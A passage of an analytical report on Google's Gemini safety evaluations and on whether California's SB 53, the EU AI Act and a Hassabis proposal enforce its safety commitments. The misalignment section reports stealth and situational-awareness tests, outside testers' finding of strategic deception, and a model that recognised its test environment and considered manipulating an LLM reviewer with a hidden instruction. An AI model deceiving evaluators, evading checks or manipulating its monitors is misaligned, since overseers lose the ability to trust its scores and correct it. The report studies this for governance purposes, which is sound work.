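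RE-Bench tasks are short and self-contained, while much of real research consists of choosing problems and coordinating long projects, so a score above 1 doesn't mean that a model can replace a research team. But the rising scores weaken Google's main argument from this benchmark. Google reasoned that because RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what researchers do, a model is unlikely to speed up AI progress much "so long as performance on this benchmark remains low". That argument was sound for a model that lagged behind people, but it has little bearing on one that beats the human solution by 27% on average, so Google needed other evidence.

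By October, Google was looking directly at its own research. For Argon, it reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. This evidence relates more closely to the lower of the two AI research CCLs than a benchmark score does, but it is much harder for outsiders to check because only Google can see how its researchers work.

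### Manipulation

Google tests its models for manipulation in studies with human participants. For Gemini 3 Pro, it recruited 610 people in the UK through an online platform. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and given manipulative techniques as an option. Others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Google measured whether participants changed their minds and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

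Google found that both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the flashcards on most measures, with no statistically significant difference between the two models. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even without instructions to persuade, but Google saw no sign that this made it more effective. The largest odds ratio for a change of belief was 3.6. If 10% of flashcard readers changed their minds, that ratio would mean about 29% of chatbot users did.

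Google reported that the Gemini 3 Pro results did not come near the alert threshold. The size of the effect alone can't confirm or refute this, because the CCL concerns systematic changes in high-stakes settings that lead to severe harm, which are very different from signing a petition after an online study. Flashcards are also a weak baseline, and a comparison with a skilled human persuader would show more clearly what the model adds.

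### Misalignment

Google's misalignment tests measure whether a model could undermine the people in charge of it, which takes stealth and an understanding of its own situation. In one stealth challenge, the model works as a customer support agent and can resolve more tickets by breaking company rules, but it loses points if occasional checks catch it. In one awareness challenge, the model can finish its task only by noticing and changing a setting that limits the length of its output.

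Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always succeeded at that awareness challenge and two others that earlier models had not solved consistently. Google still placed it below the alert threshold because its results on the remaining challenges were inconsistent. Its stealth had not improved much, and Google argues that a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause severe harm in this way.

Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google accepted that this could affect users in rare cases but thought severe harm very unlikely, because the model lacked the stealth and awareness to do much damage. That argument holds only while those abilities stay low, and one of them improved sharply in the next model.

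Google also found test records in which Gemini 3 Pro identified its environment as artificial. In one stealth challenge, its output raised the possibility that the reviewer was a language model it could manipulate with a hidden instruction. Google looked for deliberate underperformance and found none. But a model's ability to recognise tests makes all its low scores less certain, including those that keep it below an alert threshold.

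## Whether the law now enforces these promises

Google made its 2023 and 2024 pledges voluntarily, and neither text set a penalty for breaking them. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has made parts of them legally binding. If the law had been in force in March 2025, the five-week wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro's test results would probably have been illegal. The law does much less to address the complaint about safeguards, because it mostly requires a company to follow its own framework, and Google's makes few firm commitments about alerts.

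### What California requires

SB 53 followed a tougher bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) called the new bill much narrower and "very light-touch", with transparency as the means of ensuring safety. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must:

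- publish a transparency report no later than the moment it deploys a new frontier model, or an old one that it has changed substantially. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps taken under its framework;
- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification;
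- make no materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt;
- send a state agency regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

A model card can serve as the transparency report. The summaries on internal use partly address Stein-Perlman's objection that public release is the wrong moment to focus on, but outsiders won't see them because they are exempt from California's public records law.

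The penalty for a violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just large enough to be covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and it is a far smaller share of Google's. The law does not specify whether a report that is 34 days late counts as one violation or several.

The law also sets no minimum standard for the framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that a company can choose its own standards and methods but must then follow them. A weak framework can therefore be lawful. METR (2025) published a sample framework based on the European and Californian rules, but warned that it did not believe the text would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

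### How the law applies to Google

The Attorney General would first have to prove that the Gemini model in question passed 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* includes Google DeepMind among the five to eight companies covered, but also states that no current model comes within several orders of magnitude of the threshold. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a company that has never started training such a model is not covered. Outsiders would need Google's training figures to determine whether the model passed the threshold. The rest of this analysis assumes that the model is covered.

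Google has published little about how it complies. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate compliance frameworks for the Californian and European rules, and the GovAI reviewer of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomed Google's apparent decision not to do so. Version 3.1 mentions California's SB 53 only in a footnote, which links to Anthropic's compliance document. Google's frontier safety page did not mention the law in July 2026. Without a separate compliance document, version 3.1 is the obvious candidate for the framework that Google must legally follow. This helps Google's critics, because a narrower document could have left out some of the promises they care about.

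In September 2025, before the law took effect, Google dropped its promise about who approves a response plan. The law's duty to justify changes may also matter, because a similar cut today would probably need a published reason. Google DeepMind introduced tracked capability levels in April 2026 and explained them in an addition to its earlier announcement of version 3.0.

Google's staged releases make it unclear when a model counts as deployed. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). If those partners were mainly using it to defend their own software, the transparency report was due that day, not at the general release two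 weeks later. The full safety report is dated October, but a short model card in September would have been enough.

The missing model card for Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't prove a violation, because Google may have published the required information elsewhere on its website, or the model may fall outside the rule. But the Attorney General could now ask about this sort of gap.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than Google's list of severe risks. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes "with no meaningful human oversight". Google's cyber CCL also covers help given to human attackers. Google could therefore argue that a finding about such help, like the one that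 triggered Gemini 2.5 Pro's alert, is outside the law. A court would have to weigh that against the counter-argument that Google published one framework and the law requires Google to comply with it.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The usual threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, so the Act should cover more Gemini models. Developers can follow a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*, an unofficial guide, lists Google among the companies that had signed the Code by August 2025.

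Under the Code's safety chapter, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time it puts the model on the EU market. It may take up to 15 business days longer if it is acting in good faith and hands over an interim report at once. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the Code's report goes to the regulator, whereas California requires disclosure to the public. Google could therefore satisfy the AI Office on launch day without having published a report.

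From 2 August 2026, the Act as adopted in 2024 lets the European Commission fine such developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unless a later amendment moved that date, the EU can now impose a much larger penalty than California. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, into compliance.

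British lawmakers had much less power to enforce Google's promises. In late 2025, ministers described UK AISI's testing as voluntary and the government's memorandum with Google DeepMind as non-binding, so lawmakers could expect Google to keep its promises but could not use either arrangement to compel it to.

### If Google repeated the release of 25 March 2025

California's reporting rule would apply if Google released a new model today the way it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, with free access for everyone within four days, a first model card after 22 days and dangerous-capability results after 34. The Attorney General would have to show that Google had deployed a new frontier model without having the required summaries on its website. The state would not need to prove that anyone was harmed or that Google had skipped a test.

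Google would probably rely on the "experimental" label again, this time to argue that it had released the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. That exception hardly fits a chatbot that Google sells by subscription and then offers to the public for free, though it would suit sharing the model with a firm hired to attack it and report back. The defence would be even weaker once Google began charging developers, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro after ten days.

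Google might also reply that it had no results to summarise because it had not finished its assessment. But version 3.1 commits it to a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, except in low-risk cases. Google would therefore have either withheld results it had to summarise or broken its own framework by releasing the model too early. In 2025 outsiders could not tell which had happened, but a lawsuit would give the Attorney General a way to find out.

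Vague wording would let Google publish very little on launch day, though it would not excuse the delay. The law sets no length for the summaries, and Google might leave out a finding about help for human hackers. It would still have to include its CBRN results and describe the extent of outside testing, but not give the testers' names or dates. Having to describe outside testing would have made it much harder for Google to stay silent about it in April 2025.

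The rule is weaker for updates. A company explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modified model needs a new report. Version 3.1 of Google's framework ties new assessments to material gains in capability, so an update like the one on 6 May 2025 might not require one.

In the EU, a signatory that sent the AI Office nothing for 34 days would have missed even the extended deadline. The AI Office would still have to show that the model was on the EU market and above the systemic-risk threshold.

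### If Google answered an alert only with more tests

Suppose a model reaches the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL. Google reports this on launch day and releases the model with a response plan that consists only of more frequent testing.

SB 53 does not itself require safeguards after an alert, so the Attorney General would have to show that Google had broken its framework. That would be very difficult, because the word "most" and the rule on models below every CCL and TCL both give Google a defense. Even if a court accepted that only models far from the CCL can go without new safeguards, Google would still judge that distance.

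The duty to write and apply a plan is firm enough to enforce. If Google had no plan, or promised extra tests and never ran them, the Attorney General would have a good case. A claim that Google "continues to deploy mitigations" could also violate the law if it were materially misleading.

The reporting rule may help the public more than the duty to follow the framework. The framework calls for a response plan after an alert, so the plan seems to be one of the "other steps" that Google must summarise in its transparency report. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google wrote only that it continued to deploy mitigations. The law doesn't clearly require more detail than that, but critics can now ask for the summary as a legal requirement.

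The result would be different for CBRN threats, where a model that reaches the TCL needs reviewed safeguards before external release. If Google's own assessment found that the model had reached the TCL, releasing it with only a plan for more tests would be a clear breach. Google's best defence would be to argue that the model had not reached the TCL, and it would have some room to do so because it has not defined "significant" harm.

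The EU rules could reach further in both cases. The Code requires signatories to judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they market it. The AI Office could challenge that judgement, whereas California would have to show that Google broke a written promise.

### Who would notice a breach

SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions (*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025). The late report of 2025 would have been easy to catch this way, because journalists noticed the missing document within days, but a missing or neglected response plan would be much harder to spot from outside.

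Whistleblowers offer the best chance of exposing the second kind of breach, because employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks would know when Google ran a test and whether it carried out a plan. The law protects these employees if they report a violation to the Attorney General. A large developer must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

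Even a well-informed regulator would struggle to enforce vague promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that the wording of twelve companies' frameworks makes it hard to tell whether the companies have kept their commitments. A company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median, so clearer promises are evidently possible. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that frameworks still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers.

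SB 53 may make this worse, because companies that can be fined for breaking precise promises have a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones. Google has loosened its text, but it also added the TCLs after the law took effect.

The duties may not last, either. Federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) describes the US government's stated goal of replacing the patchwork of state laws with a federal framework.

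### Hassabis's proposal for review before release

In a personal manifesto that Axios covered on 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a US standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator, which operates under federal oversight. The industry would probably provide most of the funding, and independent experts would sit on the board. Under the plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, developers would at first volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market.

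The table compares this plan and SB 53 with what the British lawmakers asked for.

| Lawmakers' request | SB 53 | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Count any public access as deployment | Mostly, except access mainly for development or evaluation | "Release" not defined |
| Set a timeline for safety reports | Due by the day of deployment | Model cards encouraged, no date |
| Name the outside testers and say when they tested | Extent of their involvement only | The body would test models, but need not publish its findings |

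The lawmakers wanted information about Google's tests. Hassabis went further by proposing that an outside body eventually be able to keep a model off the market, but he called for less public disclosure than they did. Under his plan, a full 30-day review of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have started on 23 February 2025, whereas UK AISI received the model only after its launch. But the plan's "up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so in the voluntary phase a company could hand over its model the day before release and still comply.

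A compulsory test could also change the argument over alerts, because Google would no longer be the only judge of how dangerous its model was. The standards body would set its own tests for cyberattacks and biological threats, and in time develop questions that the companies had not seen. Hassabis did not specify what score a model would need, or whether strong safeguards could make up for a dangerous capability, so a model just below a CCL might still pass with ordinary protections.

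The voluntary phase could use an existing institution, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI Governance Handbook lists Google DeepMind among the companies that have agreed to let the centre evaluate their models before and after deployment. Google could give the centre each new model 30 days before launch and publish the date it did so.
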